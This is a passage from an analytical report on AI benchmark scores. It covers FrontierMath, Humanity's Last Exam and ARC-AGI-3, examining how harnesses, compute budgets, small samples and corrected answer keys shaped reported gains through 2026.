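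Epoch AI suggests three possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used a more powerful internal harness, given the model more compute per problem, or tested it on the 180 problems in the November 2024 set, whereas Epoch AI used the 290 in the February 2025 set.

The model had changed as well. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised* reports that Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the released o3 was better optimised for speed and everyday use than the December version. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested a pre-release o3 on a different benchmark, said every released version used less computing power than the one it tested, according to *Nobody’s perfect OpenAI o3 o4 reasoning models have some kinks*.

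Chance is not a plausible explanation for the 15-point gap, because the standard error of the difference is under 4 points with samples of 180 and 290 problems.

The change in tier shares probably explains less than half of the gap. Tiers 1 and 2 shrank from 75% of the benchmark to 60%, so even if o3 had solved nothing in Tier 3, its score would have fallen only from 25.2% to about 20%. This assumes that the problems within each tier stayed about equally hard, which the MIT competition gives some reason to doubt.

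Results for OpenAI's smaller o3-mini support the same conclusion. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, a sceptical essay about such scores, compares OpenAI's figure of 32% with Epoch AI's 11%. OpenAI had reported very similar o3-mini scores on Tier 3 and on the whole benchmark, so a larger share of Tier 3 problems should have made little difference. The likelier causes are the harness and the amount of computing used, plus the change of model in o3's case. OpenAI did not publish enough detail to separate these causes.

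Epoch AI's own figures still show a jump, from under 2% to about 10%, but its harness changed in between, so even this comparison is imperfect. On the log-odds scale, going from 2% to 10% is a gain of 1.7 units, and going from 2% to 25% is a gain of 2.8. The floor effect also makes the starting point imprecise. Models with true success rates of 0.2% and 1.9% both count as "under 2%", although they are 2.3 units apart, more than the gain from 2% to 10%.

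Better models therefore probably raised the score several-fold, and most of the remaining 15 points probably came from how OpenAI ran the test and which version of o3 it used.

### The larger token budget and steady gains on Tiers 1 to 3

Scores on the first three tiers then rose in smaller steps. By April 2025, o4-mini was solving around 20% of the problems, according to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*. GPT-5 scored 25% later that year.

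GPT-5 got its score under a limit of 100,000 tokens per problem. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. When Epoch AI raised the limit to 1 million, GPT-5 scored 29%, a gain of 4 points. The original limit can explain only part of that gain, because GPT-5 had exceeded it on just 3% of problems. The rest was probably variation between runs, although a model may also work differently when it is told the limit is higher.

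On 13 November 2025, Epoch AI adopted the tenfold budget as its standard and reran some recent, high-performing models. A chart of the whole series therefore mixes results from two budgets. Some older models might have scored a few points higher under the new one, but that difference is small compared with the total rise.

After the change, Gemini 3 Pro scored 38%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* lists 31.0% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 40.3% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 50% in March 2026.

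Much of this climb may have come from more reliably solving problems that earlier models could already solve occasionally. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on the 290 problems 32 times. A single run solved 29% of them, while 46% were solved in at least one run. Adding every run of every other model brought the total to 57%. In principle, then, a later model could have raised the score from 29% to 50% by solving only problems that some earlier model had already solved.

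Other problems were far too hard. Epoch AI picked ten that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, and it failed every time. As on Humanity's Last Exam, this wide range of difficulty helps explain why scores rose gradually.

### Tier 4 from 6% to 38%

Epoch AI designed Tier 4 to be harder, partly by screening problems against a model. Mathematicians earned $7,500 for each problem they wrote that o4-mini could not solve, according to Scientific American. In the first results, in July 2025, o4-mini still had the top score, 6.3%, while Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-3 and GPT-4.1 all scored 0%, according to *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025). The table shows the record scores from then until the last one on the uncorrected problems.

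| Date | Model | Solved | Score | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 3 of 48 | 6% | Before the larger token budget |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 6 of 48 | 13% | By hand on the ChatGPT website, and again on the standard harness |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 9 of 48 | 19% | Larger token budget |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 15 of 48 | 31% | By hand on the ChatGPT website |
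| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 18 of 48 | 38% | Tested before release |

Each problem is worth about 2 percentage points, so a few technical faults can noticeably change a score. Three of Gemini 3 Pro's 39 failures were connection errors that Epoch AI marked as wrong answers. Grok 4 scored 2% in a July 2025 run in which 8 of the 48 problems had such errors.

GPT-5.2 Pro's 31% looks like the biggest jump in the table, and settings probably contributed to it. Epoch AI entered the problems by hand because its harness kept timing out. Models tested manually in October 2025 had web search, which the standard harness does not offer, and GPT-5.2 Pro may have had it too. The "Pro" setting also uses a lot of computing power. GPT-5.2 at its "xhigh" setting scored 17%, below Gemini 3 Pro, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*.

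The number of problems solved by at least one model grew more evenly than the record for a single model. It was 9 after the October 2025 tests, 13 before GPT-5.2 Pro's run, 17 after it and 20 after the GPT-5.4 tests. GPT-5.2 Pro raised the record by six problems but solved only four that no model had solved before. GPT-5.4 Pro added just one, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that the problem's author had not known about. These totals partly reflect the growing number of attempts, but they suggest that the records rose largely because single models became able to solve the problems that various earlier models had solved between them.

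### What 48 problems can show

The step from Gemini 3 Pro to GPT-5.2 Pro is a difference of 12.5 points, from 9 solved problems to 15. If the two runs are independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.3125 × 0.6875 / 48 + 0.1875 × 0.8125 / 48) ≈ 0.087

or about 9 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −5 to +30 points, so a difference of this size could easily arise between two equally good models. Tier 4 would have needed about 90 problems for the same gap to reach the usual threshold of significance. On the 290 problems of Tiers 1 to 3, the standard error would have been under 4 points.

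Treating the runs as independent wastes information, however, because both models attempted the same problems. Problems that both solved or both failed don't show which model is better, so a problem-by-problem comparison uses only those that one solved and the other did not. If the models were equally good, which one solved each of these problems would be like a coin toss.

Epoch AI's published totals narrow the result of such a comparison to three possibilities. Before GPT-5.2 Pro's run, models had solved 13 problems between them, which must include the nine that Gemini 3 Pro solved. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of the 13, so Gemini 3 Pro solved either none, one or two of the problems that GPT-5.2 Pro missed.

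| Solved only by GPT-5.2 Pro | Solved only by Gemini 3 Pro | Chance of a split at least this uneven |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 3% |
| 7 | 1 | 7% |
| 8 | 2 | 11% |

The standard error falls from 9 points to between 5 and 6, so GPT-5.2 Pro was probably better on these problems under the settings used. However, only the first split would be statistically significant at the conventional 5% level.

The same model can solve different problems in different runs. The figures in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* imply that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems on the website and six on the standard harness, but only four were the same. Repeated runs would average out this variation. Record scores also tend to overstate a model's ability, because the highest of many noisy results is more likely to be a lucky one.

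None of the other steps in the table is distinguishable from chance on the independent-samples calculation. Each is a gain of three problems, or 6 points, with a standard error of 6 to 10 points. But the whole rise from 3 problems to 18 is 31 points, about four times its standard error, so the models clearly improved between July 2025 and March 2026, even though no single release can be shown to have caused a jump.

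### GPT-6 Astra and the corrected Tier 4

On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI replaced the benchmark with a second version that corrected or removed faulty problems, which can raise scores even if the models have not changed. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the new Tier 4 has 43 problems, 41 of them private. Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable, so the difference between GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% on the first version and any score on the second does not measure progress.

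GPT-6 Astra's 98% is a score on version 2 of the benchmark. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives it as 97.6%, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems. In the same table, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 87.8% (36 problems), Astra's predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0% (34), and Claude Opus 5 scored 73.2% (30). OpenAI reports each model's best score across effort settings, which favours models tested at more settings.

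Astra failed one problem and each Fable model failed five, a lead of only four problems. The problems that only one of the two models solved must therefore split 4 to 0 or 5 to 1 in Astra's favor, and two equally strong models would produce a split at least that uneven 12% or 22% of the time, respectively. Against GPT-5.6 Sol the split is 6 to 0 or 7 to 1, and the chances are 3% or 7%. Only the lead over Claude Opus 5 is clear, with a chance below 1% for either possible split. Tier 4 alone therefore gives good evidence that Astra is very strong at such problems, but weak evidence that it made a leap beyond the best earlier models.

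A score so near the ceiling cannot show how large the improvement was. From Sol to Astra, the log-odds rise by about 2.1 units, but the rise would have been only 1.4 if Astra had missed one more problem. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, suggests a modest step. Epoch AI's *AI in math* puts Astra at 166 on the index, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. With one private problem left to solve, Tier 4 has almost no room to register a better model. Epoch AI has since turned to problems that were still open in August 2026, in its FrontierMath Erdős benchmark.

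## Corrected answer keys: higher scores with no change in the models

When Epoch AI replaced the first version of FrontierMath in June 2026, it tested existing models on the repaired problems. This works as a natural experiment because the test changed while the models stayed the same. GPT-5.5 Pro, an OpenAI model from April 2026, went from 52% to 88% on Tiers 1 to 3 and from 40% to 78% on Tier 4. Most of this gain came from fixing answer-key errors, which are faulty questions or reference answers that cause correct solutions to be marked wrong.

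### How Epoch AI found the errors

Early checks had suggested that few FrontierMath problems contained errors. When the benchmark came out, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In October 2025, Epoch AI cited an original estimate of 7% and assumed 10% to be cautious.

In spring 2026, Epoch AI used AI models to help check the whole benchmark. On 11 May, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid. The corrected version came out on 12 June, after a human review. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the final share of problems with "small but critical errors" at 42%, about eight times the first estimate. The counts below come from the changelog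 in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026).

| Set | Problems in version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors | Problems in version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% | 43 |

An error can be in the problem statement, in the reference answer or in the script that compares a model's answer with it. Its location determines whether old answers can be regraded. Epoch AI had already repaired two Tier 4 problems in January 2026. In one, the grader was at fault, so Epoch AI regraded the old answers and found that GPT-5 Pro and four configurations of GPT-5.2 had solved the problem. In the other, the statement was wrong, so the old answers were useless. Epoch AI had to give the corrected problem to every model that had scored above 10% on the tier, and only two solved it.

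According to abvx's commentary *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*, many of the errors found in the June audit were lost minus signs, off-by-one answers, and mistakes in copying a correct solution into the checking code. The commentary gives no sources, but the list is plausible. FrontierMath uses all-or-nothing scoring, so with one wrong sign in a reference answer, every correct solver gets zero on that problem.

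### The false ceiling

Suppose a share e of a benchmark's items mark correct answers wrong. A perfect model then scores only

highest reachable score = 1 − e

If a share e of the problems are faulty, a model that can solve a share a of all the problems, and is equally good on the sound and faulty ones, should score a × (1 − e). Dividing an observed score by 1 − e therefore estimates what the model would have scored with a correct key. This assumes that models never get credit on faulty problems, which is roughly true on FrontierMath, where lucky guesses are rare.

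On Tiers 1 to 3, 128 of the 300 problems had errors, so e is about 43% and the ceiling was about 57%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports a score of 52.4% for GPT-5.5 Pro on the old version, which implies a true level of about 91%. The model scored 87.7% on the corrected version, according to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consultancy Digital Applied that takes the figure from a secondary leaderboard. The formula's estimate is within 4 points of the corrected score, which is 35 points higher than the old one.

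Before the repair, the ceiling was 57%, so GPT-5.4 Pro at 50.0% and GPT-5.5 Pro at 52.4% were both already near the top. Without knowing the ceiling, a reader would have placed both scores in the middle of the range, where an improving model should gain points fastest, and the 2.4-point gain would have looked small. The implied rise is from 87% to 91%, which on the log-odds scale is more than four times the rise in the raw scores.

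By October 2025, models had between them solved 165 of the 290 private problems (57%). Epoch AI guessed at the time that this share would level off below 70% even with unlimited repeated runs, and that about 20% of the problems were sound but too hard for the models. The audit implies that only 162 to 172 of the private problems were free of errors, depending on how many of the ten public problems were faulty, so the models had already solved about as many problems as there were sound ones.

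Many of the unsolved problems were therefore probably faulty, possibly including most of the ten that GPT-5 failed to solve in another 100 attempts each. They are now only weak evidence that FrontierMath contained problems far beyond the models of the time.

### Where Tier 4 departs from the formula

On Tier 4, 19 of 50 problems had errors, which puts the ceiling at 62%. Four systems have scores on both versions. Both scores for GPT-5 Pro come from Epoch AI. For the two GPT-5.5 models, the old scores come from OpenAI and the new ones from Digital Applied. Digital Applied also gives both scores for Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician. The counts are inferred from the published percentages.

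| System | Version 1 | Predicted by the formula | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 6 of 48 (13%) | 20% | 8 of 41 (20%) |
| GPT-5.5 (highest setting) | 17 of 48 (35%) | 57% | 29 of 40 (73%) |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 19 of 48 (40%) | 64% | 32 of 41 (78%) |
| AI co-mathematician | 23 of 48 (48%) | 77% | 31 of 41 (76%) |

The formula works well for GPT-5 Pro and the AI co-mathematician, but both GPT-5.5 models scored about 15 points higher than it predicts. GPT-5.5 Pro solved 13 more problems than before, but Epoch AI corrected only 12, so at least one of the gains must have come from an unchanged problem.

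The real number is probably higher. If GPT-5.5 Pro solved the corrected problems at its overall rate of 78%, about nine of the 13 gains came from corrected problems and about four from unchanged ones. The corrections and the removal of seven faulty problems, which shrank the denominator, would then explain about 30 of the 38 points.

Ordinary variation between runs could explain most of the rest. At least one of the new scores comes from a new run rather than regraded old answers. Epoch AI's data file shows that GPT-5 Pro's version 2 run started on 12 June, the day of the release. A model can easily solve a few more or fewer problems from one run to the next, as GPT-5 Pro did on the old version. If the two GPT-5.5 Pro runs are independent samples, its 14-point excess over the prediction is only about 1.3 standard errors. The settings may also have differed. Digital Applied notes that the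 AI co-mathematician's first score came without the computing limits that applied to other models, so the close fit in its row may be partly luck.

A chart that joined the two versions would show a large jump in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 took the top spot on the day of the release, with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI. On Tiers 1 to 3, the unchanged GPT-5.5 Pro scored just as high, so the whole jump from 52% came from the change of test. On Tier 4, Claude Fable 5 scored 48 points higher than GPT-5.5 Pro had on the old version. GPT-5.5 Pro gained 38 points when it was retested, so the newer model accounts for only the other 10.

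The same correction applies to the longer rise to GPT-6 Astra's 98%. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% in March 2026 corresponds to about 60% on the corrected Tier 4, and possibly more, since the GPT-5.5 models scored higher than the formula's estimates. The gain from GPT-5.4 Pro to GPT-6 Astra was therefore closer to 40 points than to 60.

Rankings changed much less than scores, and Epoch AI describes the rankings on the two versions as similar. Errors that mark correct answers wrong lower all scores by about the same factor, which leaves the order intact. GPT-5.5 Pro and the AI co-mathematician swapped places on Tier 4, but their scores differ by one problem.

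### Why the errors stayed hidden while scores were low

A model loses a × e points to a faulty key, so the loss grows with the model's ability. With e at 43%, a model that can solve 2% of the problems scores 1.1% and loses less than a point, while one that can solve 90% scores 51% and loses 39 points. When FrontierMath was new, the best models would have lost two or three problems out of 300 to errors, too few to notice on a test where they failed nearly every problem.

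Errors in an answer key are also harder for auditors to find when the models are weak. If a model fails 98% of the problems, auditors learn nothing about the key from one more failure. Once several strong models solve most of a benchmark, a problem on which they all give the same "wrong" answer is easy to spot as a possible error in the key.

Researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder used this signal to check the answer key of MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test of general knowledge. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that they ran 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 questions. The models' shared answer conflicted with the key on 69 questions, and the key was wrong on 63 of them. Epoch AI has since begun to audit benchmarks more generally, an initiative Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief*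 in October.

Answer-key errors therefore barely affect scores near the floor, but they slow the rise as scores approach 1 − e, and correcting them makes scores jump in a single day. The corrected Tier 4 seems to be free of this problem at the top of its range, since GPT-6.1 Sol scored 100% in a run that began on 29 September, according to Epoch AI's data.

### Errors in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam also has wrong reference answers, and its organisers probably made the problem worse by keeping only questions that models failed. A question with a wrong reference answer nearly always passes this filter, because even a correct response is marked wrong.

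Suppose 50 of every 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong key. About 19% of the logged attempts on HLE passed the screening, or roughly 186 in 1,000. If all 50 faulty questions are among those 186, the error rate rises from 5% to 27% before human review.

Estimates of the errors that remained in HLE after review differ. FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI for scientific research, compared HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions with the published literature in 2025 and concluded that 29% of the answers conflicted with it. The organisers' own review of biology, chemistry and health questions found an error rate of about 18%. These rates imply that a model answering every question correctly would score only about 71% or 82% in those subjects. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an error, since experts can disagree about a research question in biology but seldom about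 the value of an integer.

HLE-Verified, a checked and corrected 2026 edition of Humanity's Last Exam, allows a before-and-after comparison like the one for FrontierMath. Models scored 7 to 10 points higher overall than on the original, and 30 to 40 points higher on the items whose question or answer had been wrong. If scores on the other items did not change, these gains imply that about a quarter of the items were faulty.

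The overall gain on HLE is much smaller than the 35-point gain on FrontierMath's first three tiers, partly because fewer items were faulty and partly because the models were further from a perfect score. At the start of 2026, the best HLE score without tools was 38%, so most models answered a repaired item correctly less than half the time.

If a quarter of HLE's questions are faulty, its ceiling is about 75%. The best scores without tools have stayed between 55% and 57% since April 2026, so errors at that rate would slow further gains but not stop them. Errors alone could hold scores at 57% only if they affected more than 40% of the questions. This is possible, since FrontierMath had an error rate that high even though the first estimate was 5%.

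### Whether repairs guided by models favour models

An audit that relies on AI models could raise their scores unfairly. Models tend to flag problems where their answer conflicts with the key, so the audit corrects errors that lower their scores. It misses errors where a model made the same mistake as the problem's author, and the model still gets credit for its wrong answer. A model's fluent but mistaken argument might also persuade human reviewers to put its wrong answer into the key.

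The concern applies to FrontierMath because GPT-5.5 helped find many of the errors, according to abvx, and the two GPT-5.5 models are the ones that beat the formula on Tier 4.

However, the scores on Tiers 1 to 3 are evidence against a large bias. GPT-5.5 Pro went from 152 solved problems to 250. If its earlier successes were all on problems without errors and it repeated them, it solved 80% to 87% of the corrected problems and 88% to 94% of the unchanged ones. If reviewers had copied its answers into the key, it should have solved nearly all the corrected problems. Its lower rate on those problems may mean that errors were more common in harder problems. Claude Fable 5, from a different company, matched GPT-5.5 Pro on these tiers and beat it on Tier 4, which is hard to explain if the corrections favored GPT-5.5 in particular. HLE-Verified's gains are also evidence against a large bias, because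 models still failed most of the repaired items.

These checks would miss a bias shared by all leading models. The MMLU audit gives some idea of its size. The models' shared answer was correct in 61 of the resolved cases, while 63 keys were wrong, so copying that answer into the key would have fixed nearly all the errors, but apparently not all. The audit covered only questions on which the models disagreed with the key, so it could not count any wrong keys that matched the models' answer.

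To find those, experts would have to check a random sample of problems without seeing any model's answer. Epoch AI's second reviews in 2024 also used a random sample, but they missed most of the errors that the later audit found. A human check without AI help is independent of the models, but on problems this hard it probably catches far fewer errors.

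## ARC-AGI-3: from below 1% to 99.9% within six months

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds tests for AI, released it on 25 March 2026, when every leading model scored below 1%. On 2 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. Unlike FrontierMath, ARC-AGI-3 has no answer key to correct, but its scores depend heavily on the harness. Astra scored 99.9% in a harness that preserved its earlier reasoning and 62.7% in the plainer one that ARC Prize had used for earlier models.

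### What a player has to work out

Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has up to five keys and an undo button, and in some games can also click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so reaction speed doesn't matter. According to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), there are "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals". The prompt tells a model only that it is playing a game, that it should win, and how to submit an action. The model has to work out what each action does, what counts as winning and how to achieve it.

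Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later levels combine rules the player has already met. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the benchmark's paper, says that the designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols. Players need only basic notions such as solid objects, symmetry and gravity, so a language model's training on text should help it very little.

In the game cd82, for example, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes an attempt by Claude Opus 4.7. The model had noticed by its fourth step that one key rotated the bucket, and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never combined the two facts into a plan and scored zero. GPT-5.5 mistook the same game for a simulation of falling sand.

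ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games. Anyone can play the 25 public ones, while ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 "semi-private" games and reserves the other 55 for its own competition. It had about ten members of the public try each game and kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. The announced human score of 100% therefore means that some people can solve each game, not that a typical player solves them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, of which 145 (42%) reached the end.

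### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

On ARC Prize's two earlier benchmarks, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The tasks in ARC-AGI-1, released in 2019, are easy for people, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two testers scored 97% and 98% on the private ones. Language models improved only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, according to the benchmark's creator, François Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024). Then, in December 2024, a pre-release version of o3 that had trained on the public tasks scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing power. The long period of low scores was specific to language models, since a program that searched through combinations of hand-written rules had already reached about 20% in 2020. Models took much less time to reach high scores on the harder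 ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025. Knoop's *ARC Prize 2025 Results & Analysis* (2025) reports that the best commercial model had reached 37.6% by December, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% in July 2026.

### From actions to a score

ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on how many actions a player takes as well as on how far the player gets. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by their number of actions and takes the median player's count as the human baseline. Reasoning and tool calls don't count as actions. A model that completes the level then earns

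level score = (human baseline ÷ model's actions)²

| Model's actions, compared with the human baseline | Level score | Score without squaring |
|---|---|---|
| Same number | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 times | 44% | 67% |
| 2 times | 25% | 50% |
| 4 times | 6% | 25% |
| 5 times | 4% | 20% |
| 10 times | 1% | 10% |

ARC Prize squares the ratio so that a model can't earn much credit by blindly trying everything. The last row is an example from ARC Prize's scoring documentation, but it can't occur in an official test because ARC Prize limits costs by stopping a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. A completed level therefore scores at least 4%, and an uncompleted one scores zero.

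A model that needs fewer actions than the baseline can earn up to 115% on a level, which helps offset a slow level in the same game. The game score is an average of the level scores, weighted by level number. In a six-level game the weights add up to 21, so the first level counts for 1/21 of the score (4.8%) and the last for 6/21 (28.6%). The game score is also capped at the total weight of the completed levels, so someone who finishes only the first five of six levels can't score more than 15/21 (71%), however efficiently they play. The benchmark score is the plain average over all games.

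Suppose a model finishes three of six levels, the first with as many actions as the baseline, the second with twice as many and the third with four times as many. Its game score is (1 × 100% + 2 × 25% + 3 × 6.25%) ÷ 21, or about 8%, even though it completed half the levels.

Opus 4.7's results show how little completing an early level adds to a game's score. It finished only the first of seven levels in ka59 and scored 2.04%, out of a possible 3.6% for that level. It also finished only the first of eight levels in ar25 and scored 0.15%, which implies that it used more than four times as many actions as the baseline.

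ARC Prize changed two of the rules on 14 April 2026, three weeks after the launch. The baseline had been the second-best player's count, and the cap on a level had been 100%. ARC Prize said it changed the baseline because an unlucky early choice on at least one level could put that count out of reach. It changed the cap so that one slow level would not pull a player below 100% when that player had easily beaten the baseline everywhere else. It estimated that the two changes raised human and AI scores by about half a point. It also issued new versions of 15 public games on the same day, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026).

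There are therefore two sets of launch scores. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the scores under the original rules as 0.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 0.26% for GPT-5.4 and 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6. The foundation's paper, dated 20 April, puts Opus 4.6 first with 0.50%, followed by Gemini with 0.40% and GPT-5.4 with 0.20%. Since the new rules can't lower a score, GPT-5.4's drop must have another cause, such as a second run or revised games. The order of models this close to the floor is very weak evidence of which is better.

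### Five steps from 0.4% to 62.7%

The table shows results on the semi-private games in ARC Prize's standard harness. Claude Opus 4.8's score comes from Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, and the other scores come from ARC Prize's *Results* and its posts on individual models.

| Date (2026) | Model | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | −5.6 |
| April | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | −5.4 |
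| By July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | −4.2 |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | −2.5 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | −0.8 |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | +0.5 |

From GPT-5.5 onwards, the gains appear to accelerate when measured in percentage points (1, 6, 22 and 33) but are almost equal in log-odds (1.3, 1.7, 1.6 and 1.4). The conversion is rough, because an ARC-AGI-3 score combines completion with efficiency and isn't just the share of items solved. Even so, the rise from 0.43% to 1.5%, which few people noticed, may have been nearly as large an improvement as the rise from 30% to 63%.

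However, the shape of the percentage scale doesn't explain how fast scores rose. The log-odds increased by about 6 units in the little over five months between the launch and Astra's release. That is roughly 14 units a year, compared with 2.2 a year on Humanity's Last Exam.

Chance is also an unlikely explanation for the later steps. ARC Prize runs each test only once, and there are only 55 games. The scores would be noisiest if every game were simply won or lost. Even then, the standard error would be about 7 points for the difference between Sol and Opus 5 and about 9 points for the difference between Opus 5 and Astra. Both differences are more than three times their standard error, unlike most of the steps on FrontierMath's Tier 4.

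### OpenAI's experiment with memory

OpenAI suspected that the harness was lowering Sol's scores. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and the brief notes it wrote with them, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn.

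The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Each picture of the grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the limit leaves room for about 42 pictures. Opus 4.7 had needed 37 actions for the first level of ka59 alone, so a model in the middle of a long game would no longer have been able to see how the game began.

OpenAI changed two settings. It kept the model's private reasoning from one turn to the next, and it replaced deletion with compaction, which summarises the older part of a conversation when it grows too long. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on these games. It does not report each setting's separate effect on the score.

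The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but the two scores come from different sets of games and different harnesses. In the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. This is consistent with ARC Prize's paper, which describes the public games as easier for both people and AI, though its current testing policy describes them as harder. If the new settings had raised Sol's semi-private score by the same ratio as its public score, it would have scored roughly 22% on the semi-private games. The same gain in log-odds would have given roughly 25%. Both estimates are below Opus 5's score.

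### Astra in two harnesses

ARC Prize followed OpenAI's suggestion when it tested Astra. It ran the model in its standard harness, where a model keeps only the notes it writes, and in a "Provider Adapter" harness, which preserves private reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize reported the scores below, all from the semi-private games, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
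|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning made almost no difference. Astra scored 96.7% with its reasoning switched off, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard harness. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best standard run.

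At the bottom of the standard column, Astra unexpectedly scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning effort. This may be because the standard harness keeps the model's visible replies but discards its private reasoning. Without private reasoning, the model has to do its thinking in the reply, which it can reread on the next turn, whereas at low effort it may do that thinking privately and lose it. Each score comes from a single run, so chance may also have contributed.

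If this explanation is right, the standard harness partly measures how well a model takes notes. Astra was unusually good at note-taking. ARC Prize found that it invented a shorthand for objects, positions and planned moves that fit more information into less space than earlier models' notes did. Some of Astra's lead over Sol and Opus 5 in the standard harness may come from this skill.

### The dispute over a common harness

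ARC Prize wants to measure how well a model handles tasks that nobody has prepared it for. People solved the games at its testing centre without coaching, so it expects a system with general intelligence to do the same. A harness built for the games can supply the strategy that the model was supposed to find, and the score would then partly measure the engineers' intelligence.

ARC Prize backs this up with an experiment. It had researchers build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the whole public set. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87 but stayed at 0% on bp35. ARC Prize concludes that hand-built strategies don't carry over to unfamiliar games. The evidence for this is mixed, because neither game was among the three and the harness still worked on tr87. The experiment does show that a model scoring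 zero could read the grid and operate the controls well enough to play almost perfectly.

The other argument for a common harness is that if each company chooses its own software, nobody can tell whether a higher score comes from a better model or a better setup.

OpenAI replies that no test measures a model alone, and that a plain harness also affects the result. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and people use them this way in its products. The two settings are general features that any developer can switch on, and they contain no information about ARC-AGI-3. A harness that removes them measures the model under conditions few customers would choose.

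Chollet accepted much of this. He rejects harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but allows general settings that are open to all users. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but considers this acceptable if testers report the settings and costs clearly. The Decoder also reports a dispute about whether ARC Prize tested Sol through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. If it did, the setup explains part of the increase from Sol to Opus 5 in the table above.

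OpenAI has the better argument about what a model can do, because ARC Prize's testing policy aims to give people and AI the same procedure, and human players could remember why they had made each move. But the standard harness is still needed to measure progress over time, because it is the only one in which earlier models have official scores. ARC Prize now tests models in both harnesses and has promised to label the results.

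### Scoring rule, harness and model

The most widely quoted comparison, Sol's 7.8% against Astra's 99.9%, uses scores from different harnesses. OpenAI put the two numbers side by side in its launch table and explained in a footnote that the harnesses differed. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the like-for-like comparison as 7.8% against 62.7%, and admits that TNW's launch coverage missed this.

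The semi-private scores can be arranged by model and harness, with the estimate from above filling the missing cell.

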